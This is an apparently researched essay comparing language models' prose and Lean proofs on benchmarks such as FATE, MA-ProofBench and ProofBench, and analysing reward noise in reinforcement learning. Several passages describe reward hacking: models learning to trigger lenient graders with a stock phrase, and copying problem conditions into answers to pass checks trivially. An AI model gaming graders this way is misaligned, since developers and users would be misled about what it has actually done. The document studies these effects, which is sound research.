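*FATE* (Jiang, He et al., 2025) collects algebra problems at three levels. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 honours- or graduate-level problems, and FATE-X has 100 problems at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams. Each model received a problem in words together with its Lean statement, and had 64 attempts to prove it in Lean, with up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. The score, pass@64, is the share of problems that a model proved at least once.

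The models dated from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several specialised Lean provers. The best proved 62.7% of FATE-M, but none proved more than 3% of FATE-H or any of FATE-X. Without being told to, most of the models wrote a prose argument before the Lean, so mathematicians could mark the prose separately. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-R1's prose was correct for 71% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X. Its Lean was never correct on either set, even with 64 attempts. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who had two and a half hours to answer five problems in prose, solved 73% of FATE-H and 21% of FATE-X.

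*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in mathematical analysis, using 200 theorems, half at undergraduate level (Level I) and half from PhD qualifying exams (Level II). Open models got 32 attempts at each Lean proof, while proprietary models got only eight because of the cost. GPT-5.5 proved the most, with 16% of Level I and 5% of Level II, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with it on Level II. Three open models also wrote one natural-language proof per theorem, which GPT-5.5 graded. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 got 90 of the 100 Level I theorems and 75 of the 100 Level II theorems fully right in natural language, but in Lean it proved only one from Level I and none from Level II.

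The gap is smaller in *QuantumLean-Bench*, a set of 932 problems from quantum physics, chemistry, computing and neighbouring fields, where each answer earns zero, one or two marks. In prose, GPT-5.4 averaged 98.1% of the marks, and 96.1% of its answers were fully correct. The Lean figures, which seem to be for the same model, were 62.1% and 36.1%. They imply that about half of the Lean answers earned one mark. A formal requirement gives no credit for partly correct answers, so 36.1% is the better guide.

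| Problems | Model | Right in prose | Right in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H (100) | DeepSeek-R1 | 71%, one attempt, expert marking | 0%, 64 attempts |
| FATE-X (100) | DeepSeek-R1 | 33%, one attempt, expert marking | 0%, 64 attempts |
| MA-ProofBench Level I (100) | GLM-5.1 | 90%, one attempt, marked by GPT-5.5 | 1%, 32 attempts |
| MA-ProofBench Level II (100) | GLM-5.1 | 75%, one attempt, marked by GPT-5.5 | 0%, 32 attempts |
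| MA-ProofBench Level I (100) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85%, one attempt, marked by GPT-5.5 | 7%, 32 attempts |
| MA-ProofBench Level II (100) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66%, one attempt, marked by GPT-5.5 | 2%, 32 attempts |
| QuantumLean-Bench (932) | GPT-5.4 | 96.1%, full marks on a rubric | 36.1%, full marks on a rubric |

GLM-5.1's raw tax was 89 problems out of 100 at Level I and 75 at Level II, which is close to losing everything.

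### Asking for Lean also weakened the prose

Some of the loss came before the model had written any Lean. DeepSeek-R1 scored 33% on FATE-X for the prose it wrote on the way to a Lean proof. When Jiang and colleagues asked for only a natural-language proof, it scored 43%. When they also showed it the Lean statement but still asked only for prose, it scored 39%. Seeing the Lean statement therefore lowered the score by four points, and having to write Lean lowered it by another six. Telling the model to set out its mathematics first did not help, as it then scored 32%.

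These are single attempts at 100 problems, so chance could account for some of the ten points. Still, this is the closest the three studies come to a matched pair of runs with and without the requirement. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in prose first, but its reasoning was still worse when it had to write Lean afterward. This counts against the idea that a formal requirement does little harm if a model can reason in prose.

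Jiang and colleagues found only a few cases in which writing Lean helped. In one, DeepSeek-R1 was counting the elements of a finite group and left out those of composite order. Its attempt to express the count in Lean exposed the omission, and it corrected the formula.

### How fair the comparisons are

The number of attempts favors Lean, at 64 or 32 against one. The models also had plenty of room to write. On FATE, 64 attempts of 64,000 tokens come to about four million tokens per problem. But the models had to write each proof in one go. They couldn't run it, read the error messages and fix the line that failed, as people do when they write Lean. The zero scores therefore come from an unusually harsh version of the task.

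A language model, GPT-5.5, graded the prose proofs in MA-ProofBench, but the gap between prose and Lean is too wide for grading errors to matter much. GPT-5.5 accepted 90 of GLM-5.1's Level I prose proofs. If half of those were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have 45 correct proofs in prose, compared with one in Lean.

Human markers can also be too strict. Jiang and colleagues print some of the mistakes that their experts found, and one of them, from commutative algebra, appears to be correct. DeepSeek-R1 had written that an Artinian local ring is a Gorenstein ring if a part of it called the socle has dimension one. This is a standard textbook theorem, but the experts marked it as false and said it needs an extra condition. Local rings in general do need that condition, but Artinian ones satisfy it automatically. The experts reported that every attempt they examined made this "mistake", so they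 may have failed some correct proofs.

The Lean version of a problem can also give away its answer. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this Easy Mode. Its example is a 1962 olympiad problem that asks for all real numbers *x* satisfying an inequality with square roots. An existing Lean version assumes that *x* satisfies the inequality and requires a proof that *x* lies in a stated interval. This gives away the answer and omits half of the task, which is to prove that every number in the interval satisfies the inequality. In Hard Mode, the system has to find the set of solutions itself and then prove that it contains every solution and no other numbers.

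Hard Mode answers need a separate check, because Lean will accept "the set of all *x* that satisfy the inequality" as the answer, which is true and trivial to prove. Liu and colleagues found models copying a problem's conditions into their answers in this way, and had to check some results by hand to exclude such proofs.

They also measured how much it helps a prover to be given the answer. With the answers supplied, the open prover Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 215 of the 244 problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level mathematics, and 43 of the 660 Putnam competition problems in PutnamBench. When a second model first worked out the answers in prose and wrote them into the statements, the prover solved 201 and 36. When it had to find the answers itself, it solved only 57 and 23. Hard Mode therefore reduces the number of proofs only a little if a model that reasons in prose can help,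 but greatly if the prover works alone.

Easy Mode can't explain the gaps in algebra and analysis. Most of those problems begin "prove that", so they have no answer to reveal. Where a Lean statement does contain a hint, it raises the formal score.

Liu and colleagues draw a stronger contrast from PutnamBench. Their system found the right answer in prose for 293 of the 340 problems that have a final answer (86%), while they report that formal provers proved fewer than 10%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a correct answer requires much less than a proof. The formal figure also comes from open provers that were well behind the leaders. Liu and colleagues mention that ByteDance's Seed-Prover had already solved more than half of PutnamBench, and AxiomProver's twelve out of twelve on the 2025 exam makes the 10% figure look even more outdated.

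### Where the Lean proofs went wrong

Jiang and colleagues examined the FATE-H attempts in which the prose argument was right but the Lean was wrong. There were 71 from DeepSeek-R1 and 39 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover built on the same base model. The Lean departed from the prose argument in only three of the 110, so most of the failures came from expressing a correct argument in Lean.

In 70 of DeepSeek-R1's 71 attempts and 35 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 39, the model referred to something that mathlib doesn't contain or misused something it does contain. One proof needed the basic fact that the kernel of a group homomorphism is a normal subgroup, which a proof for a human reader could use without citing a name. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cited it as `MonoidHom.ker_normal`, which follows the pattern of many mathlib names but isn't what mathlib calls this fact.

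Jiang and colleagues suggested giving models a way to search the library. Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *FormalProofBench* and found that some models made long runs of searches for lemmas that don't exist. The stronger models tended to run code early and to search only when they hit a gap.

Types caused about as much trouble. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "real number" or "set of real numbers", and Lean rejects a step whose types don't fit. Pu and colleagues found that the most common confusion in analysis was between ordinary real numbers and the extended non-negative reals, which include infinity. One of their Level I theorems shows how easily this happens. If *f* is integrable, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the integral of |*f*| over a set *E* is less than ε whenever the measure of *E* is less than δ. On paper, ε and δ are both small positive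 numbers. In mathlib, the integral is a real number, but the measure of *E* is an extended non-negative real, because some sets have infinite measure.

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test by a company that evaluates language models, includes an example of what it takes to get this right. The problem is to find a bounded continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to zero but whose *p*-th power has an infinite integral for every *p* > 0. A natural-language proof can be very short:

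> Take *f*(*x*) = 1/log(*x* + 2). The logarithm grows more slowly than any power of *x*, so for large *x* the *p*-th power of *f*(*x*) is greater than 1/*x*, and the integral of 1/*x* diverges.

The accepted Lean proof uses the same function and takes 66 lines, several of which only convert *p* between the two kinds of number.

Other attempts were unfinished. Lean lets an author write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, but a file that contains it proves nothing. In one FATE attempt, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote `sorry` three times, with comments noting that continuity, injectivity and surjectivity were still to be shown. Pu and colleagues classed 80 of the Level II failures they sampled from Gemini 3.1 Pro as incomplete, far more than for the other two models. Some of these proofs relied on a tactic that couldn't prove the goal, such as using `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities,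 on a nonlinear inequality.

Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, tried to separate difficulty with single steps from difficulty with whole proofs. They broke the textbook solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises into 26,116 steps and stated each step as a small Lean theorem that assumes the earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.86% of a sample of 280 steps within eight attempts, but they proved 21.43% and 13.93%, respectively, of the 280 exercises those steps came from.

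Errors compound over a long proof, which explains part of this drop. The average exercise has 8.66 steps. If each step succeeded independently 87.86% of the time, the whole proof would succeed about a third of the time. The real figures are lower. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues gave every attempt the same limit of 8,192 tokens, whether it was for a single step or a complete proof. Another is that a model proving a whole exercise had to choose the steps itself, while the textbook supplied them in the single-step tests. The two models tied on single steps but differed on whole exercises, which suggests that putting a proof together is a separate skill.

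Many of these errors stem from a shortage of Lean training data. Jiang and colleagues counted more than 1.7 million lines in Mathlib, which is a small training set for a language model. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which was trained on a large number of Lean proofs, solved 3.6% of Level I within eight attempts, compared with 0.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.25% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Nemotron uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, and Pu and colleagues think its Lean training probably explains the result.

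The same shortage may have caused the collapse in Hard Mode. According to Liu and colleagues, all existing methods for automatically producing Lean training problems put the answer in the statement. The provers therefore had little practice at filling it in.

### Good at mathematics, poor at Lean

Formal skill does not merely follow mathematical skill. At both levels of MA-ProofBench, GLM-5.1 got more natural-language proofs right than DeepSeek-V3.2 (90 to 85 and 75 to 66), but DeepSeek-V3.2 got more Lean proofs right (7 to 1 and 2 to 0).

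The differences in prose are small and could be partly luck, given one attempt per theorem and a fallible grader, so it is safer to call the two models about equal at the mathematics. The 7-to-1 difference in Lean is more reliable than it looks, because each model made 3,200 attempts at Level I. About 67 of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts succeeded, compared with 2 of GLM-5.1's, a roughly thirtyfold difference between models of similar mathematical ability.

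The FATE results show the same pattern. On FATE-H, DeepSeek-R1's prose solutions were correct for 71% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's for only 39%, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three problems in Lean and DeepSeek-R1 solved none. In the tests by Ravi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 proved 8% of the problems with its extended reasoning switched off and 3% with it on.

This evidence suggests that writing Lean is a partly separate skill, which a good mathematical model can lack simply because of what its developer chose to train it on. There is therefore reason to expect the gap to shrink quickly once developers care about it. In Vals AI's results from October 2026, two successors of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, scored 50% and 49%. The thirtyfold difference seen on MA-ProofBench had apparently disappeared, although the problems and tools were different.

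### From a third of the problems to all of them

Ravi and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2025 on 200 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams. Each model had 40 turns per problem, in which it could search mathlib and run Lean code before submitting one proof. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 33.5% of the problems, Gemini 3 Pro 18.5% and GPT-5 17%. Opus averaged 67 minutes and $1.34 per problem.

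Some of the same researchers work at Vals AI, whose *ProofBench* gives models the same tools and the same limit of 40 turns. In results from 29 October 2026, four systems proved all 100 of its private problems: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised system from Logical Intelligence. Four other general models, including GPT-6 Astra, missed only one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed less than six minutes and 56 cents per problem.

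Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions of its test, so the rise from 33.5% to 100% does not reliably measure progress. The October table allows a better comparison because every model in it attempted the same 100 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, proved 26% of them, and Gemini 4 Argon proved 99%. Progress is also uneven. The median score among the 54 models was 58%, and some well-known models scored much lower.

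Some of the low scores have causes other than weak mathematics or poor Lean skills. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually used up its 40 turns without submitting anything. Nearly every proof it did submit was correct.

Tools and budget clearly account for part of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 21% of the ProofGap exercises, which come from an undergraduate textbook, with eight attempts of 8,192 tokens each. It proved 83% of Vals AI's graduate problems, which should be harder, when it could test its code as it went and used an average of 1.26 million tokens. The two budgets aren't strictly comparable, because Vals AI's token count probably includes text the model read as well as text it wrote.

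Increasing AlephProver's spending limit from $75 to $500 per problem raised its score only from 99% to 100%, and just one of its proofs cost more than $75.

Nobody ran a matching test in prose on these 100 problems, so they don't provide a full comparison. But the top four systems solved all of them, so the formal requirement can't have lowered their scores. It may still have made the work slower and more expensive, and full marks may hide a gap here, as they can at the olympiad.

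### Definitions that mathlib lacks

The perfect scores come from tests that leave out problems whose objects nobody has defined in Lean. Ravi and colleagues chose only problems that a person could both state and prove with mathlib as it stood, and they acknowledge that its contents limited what they could include. Vals AI supplies every problem with a Lean statement that people have written and reviewed, which also requires the objects to be defined in Lean.

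In FATE-X, 38 of the 100 problem statements needed definitions that mathlib didn't have, an average of 2.4 per problem. The missing definitions included Gorenstein rings and local complete intersections, which are established concepts at the level of a hard PhD exam in algebra. Jiang and colleagues describe algebra as mathlib's most developed area, so the share is probably higher for research problems in fields that mathlib covers less well.

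The zeros on FATE-X in 2025, however, came from the models' poor command of Lean, not from gaps in the library. The specialists who prepared the problems wrote the missing definitions into the files, so the models didn't have to. The other 62 problems needed no new definitions, and the models proved none of those either. Missing definitions become the main obstacle only for a system that can already write Lean well.

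A prover given a definition still lacks the basic results about it. The Lean file for one FATE-X problem defines what it means for an element to be "almost integral" over a ring, then goes straight to the theorem. A textbook would first give a page of simple lemmas about the definition. DeepSeek-R1 rarely tried to prove such lemmas.

Newer systems do prove the missing lemmas they need. One of Vals AI's problems, from Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry, is about how the dimension of a variety drops when a hypersurface cuts through it. To prove it, Harmonic's Aristotle first wrote about 450 lines of supporting dimension theory. AlephProver's proof of the same problem cost $113, against an average of about $9. Vals AI's notes say no language model had proved the problem, but three have since scored 100% on the set that contains it, so they must have proved it too. A missing lemma now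 seems to make a proof more expensive for a strong system, but not impossible.

A missing definition is harder to deal with, because people have to check it. Pu and colleagues met a small version of this problem when formalising a theorem about the point of a closed convex set nearest to a given point. The original wording didn't say that the set must be non-empty, since any reader would assume it, but they had to add this assumption in Lean because the statement is false without it. For each theorem, three further experts translated the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two of them had to approve it.

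Writing formal statements for exam problems takes a manageable amount of time. Five specialists wrote the Lean statements for FATE-H and FATE-X in five workshops of more than five hours each, and two reviewers then each spent over 20 hours on corrections. If all five specialists attended every workshop, the total is at least 165 hours for 200 problems, or about 50 minutes per problem. Research papers often build on longer chains of definitions, where each definition must be correct before the ones that depend on it can be.

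Axiom's formalisation of the Stacks Project may already have filled many of the gaps in FATE-X, since the Stacks Project covers Gorenstein rings and local complete intersections. Mathlib will not necessarily adopt those definitions, because people have to read and approve whatever goes into it. Better provers make it easier to write the definitions and the lemmas around them, and most of the gap that FATE and MA-ProofBench measured has already proved temporary for this reason. Better provers do much less to reduce the time experts need to check that each definition means what mathematicians mean by it.

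## Why exact feedback can make reinforcement learning more efficient

A model that writes poor Lean can improve by practising against the proof checker, and much of the case for a capability boost rests on how well this works. The argument runs:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earns reward.
2. Errors in the reward slow the model's learning or teach it the wrong thing.
3. A proof checker makes no errors about whether a formal proof proves its formal statement.
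4. A model therefore learns more per attempt from a proof checker than from a fallible grader.

The conclusion also assumes that the model succeeds in Lean about as often as it does in prose. On graduate problems, the models of 2025 succeeded far less often in Lean than in prose. With a simple model of a grader's errors, we can calculate how much lower the success rate in Lean can be before exact feedback loses its advantage.

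### What random errors cost

Suppose a grader accepts correct proofs at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, and nothing else about a proof affects its verdict. Correct proofs then score *a* on average and wrong ones score *b*, so the difference that training relies on is *a* − *b*. This difference is 1 for a proof checker, which has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and 0.9 for a grader with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor, *a* − *b*.

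The loss is much larger when correct proofs are rare. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, ten of the proofs are right, and the grader accepts nine or ten of them. It also accepts about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so five out of six rewards go to wrong proofs.

To put this as a formula, let *p* be the model's true success rate. The grader accepts a share *q* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p* of all attempts. Anyone who wants to recover *p* from *q* has to subtract *b* and divide by *a* − *b*, and the division magnifies the random variation in the sample. With *n* attempts, the variance of the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for the proof checker and *q*(1 − *q*)/[(*a* − *b*)²*n*] for the grader. To be equally precise, the grader therefore needs more attempts by a factor of

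> *q*(1 − *q*) / [(*a* − *b*)² *p*(1 − *p*)]

This comes to about 6.9 when *p* is 1% and 1.2 when *p* is 50%.

On hard problems, nearly all the extra attempts that an imperfect grader requires are due to the wrong proofs it accepts. At *p* = 1%, a grader that accepts every correct proof but also accepts 5% of wrong ones needs 6.3 times as many attempts as the checker. A grader that rejects 5% of correct proofs but never accepts a wrong one needs only 1.05 times as many. This difference helps Lean, because training with it does reject some correct proofs in practice. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, counts a proof as a failure if the checker runs out of time.

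The factor is only a rough guide to training time, because training has to find which changes to the model raise the success rate, not just estimate that rate. It is still relevant because training finds those changes by comparing scores, and noisier scores are harder to compare. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of noisy rewards, also finds that *a* − *b* is the quantity that matters. When it is positive, random errors mainly change how long learning takes. When it is zero, the model does not improve, and when it is negative, wrong solutions take over. On this account, a model trained with a mediocre grader should still succeed eventually.

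### How much worse a model can be in Lean

The comparison so far assumes the same success rate in both formats. Suppose instead that the model solves a problem 1% of the time in prose and less often in Lean, that an attempt takes the same compute in either format, and that the developer wants to estimate each success rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value. This takes about 68,500 attempts with the grader above. With the proof checker, it takes 9,900 attempts at a 1% success rate and more at lower rates. Formal training needs fewer attempts as long as the Lean success rate is above about 0.15%.

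| Success rate in prose | Accepted proofs that are wrong | Attempts the grader needs, relative to a checker at the same success rate | Lean success rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 6.9 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 32% | 1.7 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 85% | 1% | 1.5 | 80% |

On a very hard problem, a model can succeed almost seven times less often in Lean than in prose and still learn more from the checker. If it usually solves the problem in prose, its Lean success rate must be nearly as high. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 85 of the 100 undergraduate theorems in MA-ProofBench right in prose, but only about 2% of its Lean attempts succeeded. If those averages held for every theorem, it would have needed a Lean success rate of about 80% to learn more from the checker.

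That benchmark didn't let models test their code, and newer models are much better at Lean. Costs also differ between formats. If a Lean attempt costs three times as much as one in prose, the lowest figure in the last column rises from 0.15% to about 0.44%.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real graders make systematic errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable verifiers, points out that a model can learn to trigger such errors but not random ones. For example, Cai and colleagues cite findings that language models used as graders accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

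Suppose the grader from the previous example accepts 60% of wrong proofs that begin with such a phrase. On a problem with a 1% success rate, an ordinary attempt earns an average reward of 0.059. Adding the phrase raises this by about 0.54, to about 0.60, while doubling the success rate to 2% raises it by only 0.009. Training will therefore push the model toward the phrase about 60 times as hard as toward better mathematics. The grader still accepts correct proofs more often than wrong ones, with or without the phrase, so a positive *a* − *b* does not prevent this.

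Cai and colleagues tested the effect of systematic grading errors by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions with a deliberately flawed reward. The reward accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. The same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. The model's average score on six benchmarks fell to 17.6%, from 20.3% before any reinforcement learning, even though the reward accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones in both formats. Two versions of the training rule that adjusted for the errors reached 31.2% and 31.9%. A developer who knows roughly how often a grader errs may therefore be able to repair much of the damage without a proof checker.

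They also compared two ordinary sources of reward, a simple program that compares final answers and a small language model acting as judge. All four models they tested had a lower average when trained on the judge's scores. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, the average was 29.6% with the judge and 41.1% with the program. Training with the judge lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average from 12.6% to 8.7%.

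The simple program was far from exact. According to an analysis that Cai and colleagues cite, more than 38% of the answers that one such program marked wrong were right, and it had often rejected them because their format was unexpected. But the simple program rarely accepts a wrong answer, which is the most harmful error in the calculation above. These questions had short final answers, so the result supports the argument about proofs only by analogy.

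Systematic grading errors do not always ruin training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested a set of automatic checks that were naturally too lenient. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 points compared with a stricter set. Yet the outputs they wrongly accepted did not become more common in any of the three model families, all of which had produced such outputs before training. Systematic errors can therefore damage training with some graders and be mostly harmless with others, and a developer may not know in advance which kind of grader they have. A proof checker removes that uncertainty, at least for the formal statement.

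### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

AlphaProof is the largest published example of training on exact feedback. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its method in detail. Its core network has 3 billion parameters, which is small by language-model standards. Given the current goals in a Lean proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, discards those that fail and spends more effort on the promising branches.

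The network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. Reinforcement learning needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million natural-language problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, producing multiple versions of each problem.

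AlphaProof then repeatedly tried to prove or disprove these statements. Each tactic in a proof subtracted one point from its score, so shorter proofs scored better. When a proof split into several goals, only the longest branch counted, which rewarded splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty. A scheduling program gave high priority to new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and low priority to those it had mastered or never solved. The program also allowed more search after failures.

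Only successful proofs and disproofs went back into training. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof is especially valuable here, because the model would learn to imitate any wrong proof it accepted. With the grader from the earlier calculation and a success rate of 1%, five out of six new examples would be wrong, whereas with Lean all of them are valid proofs of their formal statements.

Those statements often misstated the original problems. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid Lean proof, and it could earn credit for disproving a false statement. But mistranslation can distort the mix of problems that a system practises on. The translator was right on 81.3% of the algebra problems and only 33.3% of the combinatorics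 problems. AlphaProof at its best later solved 72.6% of past olympiad problems in algebra and 20.3% in combinatorics. Combinatorics may be hard for both systems, but worse practice material could also have contributed to AlphaProof's lower score there.

A proof of the wrong statement does not answer the user's original question, and provers have sometimes satisfied a checker without proving what people meant. Hubert and colleagues reran every finished proof through the standard Lean program and confirmed that it used only Lean's three usual axioms. For the 2024 olympiad, experts wrote the Lean statements themselves to guard against mistranslated problems, which rerunning Lean cannot detect.

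After training, AlphaProof was much stronger than its predecessors. It proved 27.9% of a held-out set of Putnam problems, using an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model, had proved 5.3% of the same set, though with a different and unstated amount of computing. Training also made AlphaProof's search more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, which earlier versions could not match even with vastly more search.

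AlphaProof shows that reinforcement learning on exact feedback can work at a large scale. Hubert and colleagues report no matching run with a less reliable checker or natural-language proofs, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the feedback being exact.

### More information from the same checker

Smaller projects offer more controlled comparisons. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) was an early open prover whose developers used Lean's verdicts as the reward. Reinforcement learning raised its miniF2F score from 48.2% to 50.0% with 32 attempts per problem, according to *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The gain was modest, and later researchers have tried to get more information from the checker than a yes or no.

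In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) scored each tactic in a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic gets a score of 1. If Lean rejects it, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the failed tactic and all later ones get −0.1. They subtracted the average success rate on the problem from these scores, applied the result to the first token of each tactic (usually its name), and added the ordinary reward for the whole proof. They trained two 7-billion-parameter provers this way on 10,000 samples and compared them with versions trained only on the whole-proof reward.

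Ji and colleagues instead let the model run its proof in Lean, read the error messages and write a revised version. The reward depended on whether Lean accepted the result. Their comparison models received the same reward but could not see the errors.

All of the scores below allow 32 attempts per problem. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate textbook exercises.

| Starting model | Test | Before this training | Accept-or-reject reward only | With richer feedback |
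|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean (Kim and Yun) | miniF2F | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| STP-Lean (Kim and Yun) | ProofNet | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP (Kim and Yun) | miniF2F | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP (Kim and Yun) | ProofNet | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill (Ji and colleagues) | miniF2F | 63.1% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ji and colleagues) | miniF2F | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

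The plain reward, an exact verdict on whole proofs, raised only one of the six scores by more than half a point, which suggests that exactness alone is not enough. It did somewhat better with 64 attempts, adding 1.2 points to STP-Lean's miniF2F score. The gains may have been small partly because these models had already learned much of what they could from such verdicts. Ji and colleagues suggest this for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had already undergone reinforcement learning.

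The richer feedback scored slightly higher than the plain reward in every row. A point on miniF2F is between two and three problems, and Kim and Yun's scores typically varied by up to a point between repeated tests. With 64 attempts, the tactic scores made no difference to STP-Lean's score on ProofNet.

Lean's verdict on a single tactic is also of limited help, because Lean can accept a mistaken step and report an error only at a later one. In the proof that *mn* is even, the mistaken line `use k` produces no error until `ring` fails two lines later. Kim and Yun's rule would give `use k` the milder penalty of −0.05 and `ring`, which is not at fault, the harsher −0.1.

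In Leanabell-Prover-V2, most of the benefit came from reading the errors while answering. The model built on Kimina-Prover proved 64.7% of miniF2F with its first drafts, up from 63.1% before this training but slightly below the 65.5% for the comparison model trained with the plain reward. Revising the failed drafts raised its score to 68.4%. So the training improved the model's ability to repair Lean proofs more than its ability to write them in one attempt.

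Ji and colleagues had less success with finer rewards. A bonus for accepted proofs that used fewer tactics raised the score from 68.4% to 69.2%, but a bonus for using powerful tactics lowered it to 68.0%, and one for closing goals quickly lowered it to 67.2%. These results do not really contradict Kim and Yun's, because the bonuses only rank proofs that Lean has already accepted. Kim and Yun's scores distinguish among rejected proofs, which the plain reward treats alike.

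Kim and Yun found that a five-second limit on checking each proof was too short, because the checker ran out of time on even fairly simple proofs. A 15-second limit gave the best overall results, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, even though a shorter limit can only make the checker reject more correct proofs. They explain this by saying that shorter limits favor short proofs, which are less likely to contain errors. If so, a less accurate reward can sometimes train a better prover.

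### When every attempt fails

A model can fail to learn from a proof checker even if the checker is always right. GRPO, a common training method that Kim and Yun also used, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

This happens often on hard problems. Ji and colleagues used groups of 24 attempts. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, only 21% of such groups contain a success. At 0.15%, the success rate at which formal training lost its advantage in the earlier example, about 3.5% do. The earlier example also assumed tens of thousands of attempts at one problem, whereas Ji and colleagues report that training rarely uses more than 8 to 32. They think formal provers still achieve less than natural-language models with the same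 number of attempts, which is the opposite of what the argument for exact feedback predicts.

DeepSeek-R1's results on FATE-H are an extreme case of this problem. None of its Lean attempts at those algebra problems succeeded, so training on whole-proof verdicts would have changed nothing. But most of its prose proofs were right, so even a fairly unreliable grader could have rewarded many of them.

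Developers can get around this in several ways, the simplest of which is to avoid such problems. Ji and colleagues trained only on statements that the model could prove in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. This left 3,800 statements for Kimina-Prover and 1,700 for the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They acknowledge that a strong prover may run short of useful problems, because difficult Lean statements are scarce.

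AlphaProof got around the shortage by making its own problems. When it could not prove a theorem, it generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and trained on those. Proving the easier variants earned rewards when the original theorem provided none. On past olympiad problems, AlphaProof scored 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem. Training on variants raised the score to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem, 100 times as much computing as the search, and to 58.3% with 500 TPU-days, 1,000 times as much.

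Another approach is to divide the proof. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports that training a model to break theorems into lemmas got past plateaus in reinforcement learning and used attempts more efficiently than writing whole proofs. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and the model can prove each one half the time. If it has to write the whole proof at once, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If it can work on one lemma at a time and keep each success, it needs about 20 attempts at single lemmas, assuming it has chosen the right lemmas.

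Exact feedback is an advantage in proofs with many lemmas, because nobody has to revisit a lemma once the checker has accepted it. With the grader from the earlier example, 5% of the accepted lemmas would be wrong, so about 40% of the finished ten-lemma proofs would contain at least one mistake. Lean's advantage grows with the length of the proof.

### No comparison at equal compute

None of these experiments compares the two formats at equal compute. Kim and Yun compare one Lean reward with another, as do Ji and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues compare ways of grading final answers. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) comes closer. It uses formal verification to train models on logic problems stated in natural language, and it records training time and answer length. But it studies how to reward the reasoning, and it doesn't compare a model that must write Lean with one that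 may answer in prose.

A fair experiment would have to count the resources used for translation and grading as well as the proof attempts. Translating AlphaProof's training problems into Lean took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 then used for its main reinforcement learning. A model that learns from natural-language proofs could have used the original million problems without translation, though its developer would have needed resources to grade the proofs. Some of the translation work wouldn't need repeating, since other provers can train on the same Lean statements. But for a single training run of AlphaProof's size, translation would use more than half of the formal system's compute budget.

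## Training with fallible graders, and whether skill transfers between formats

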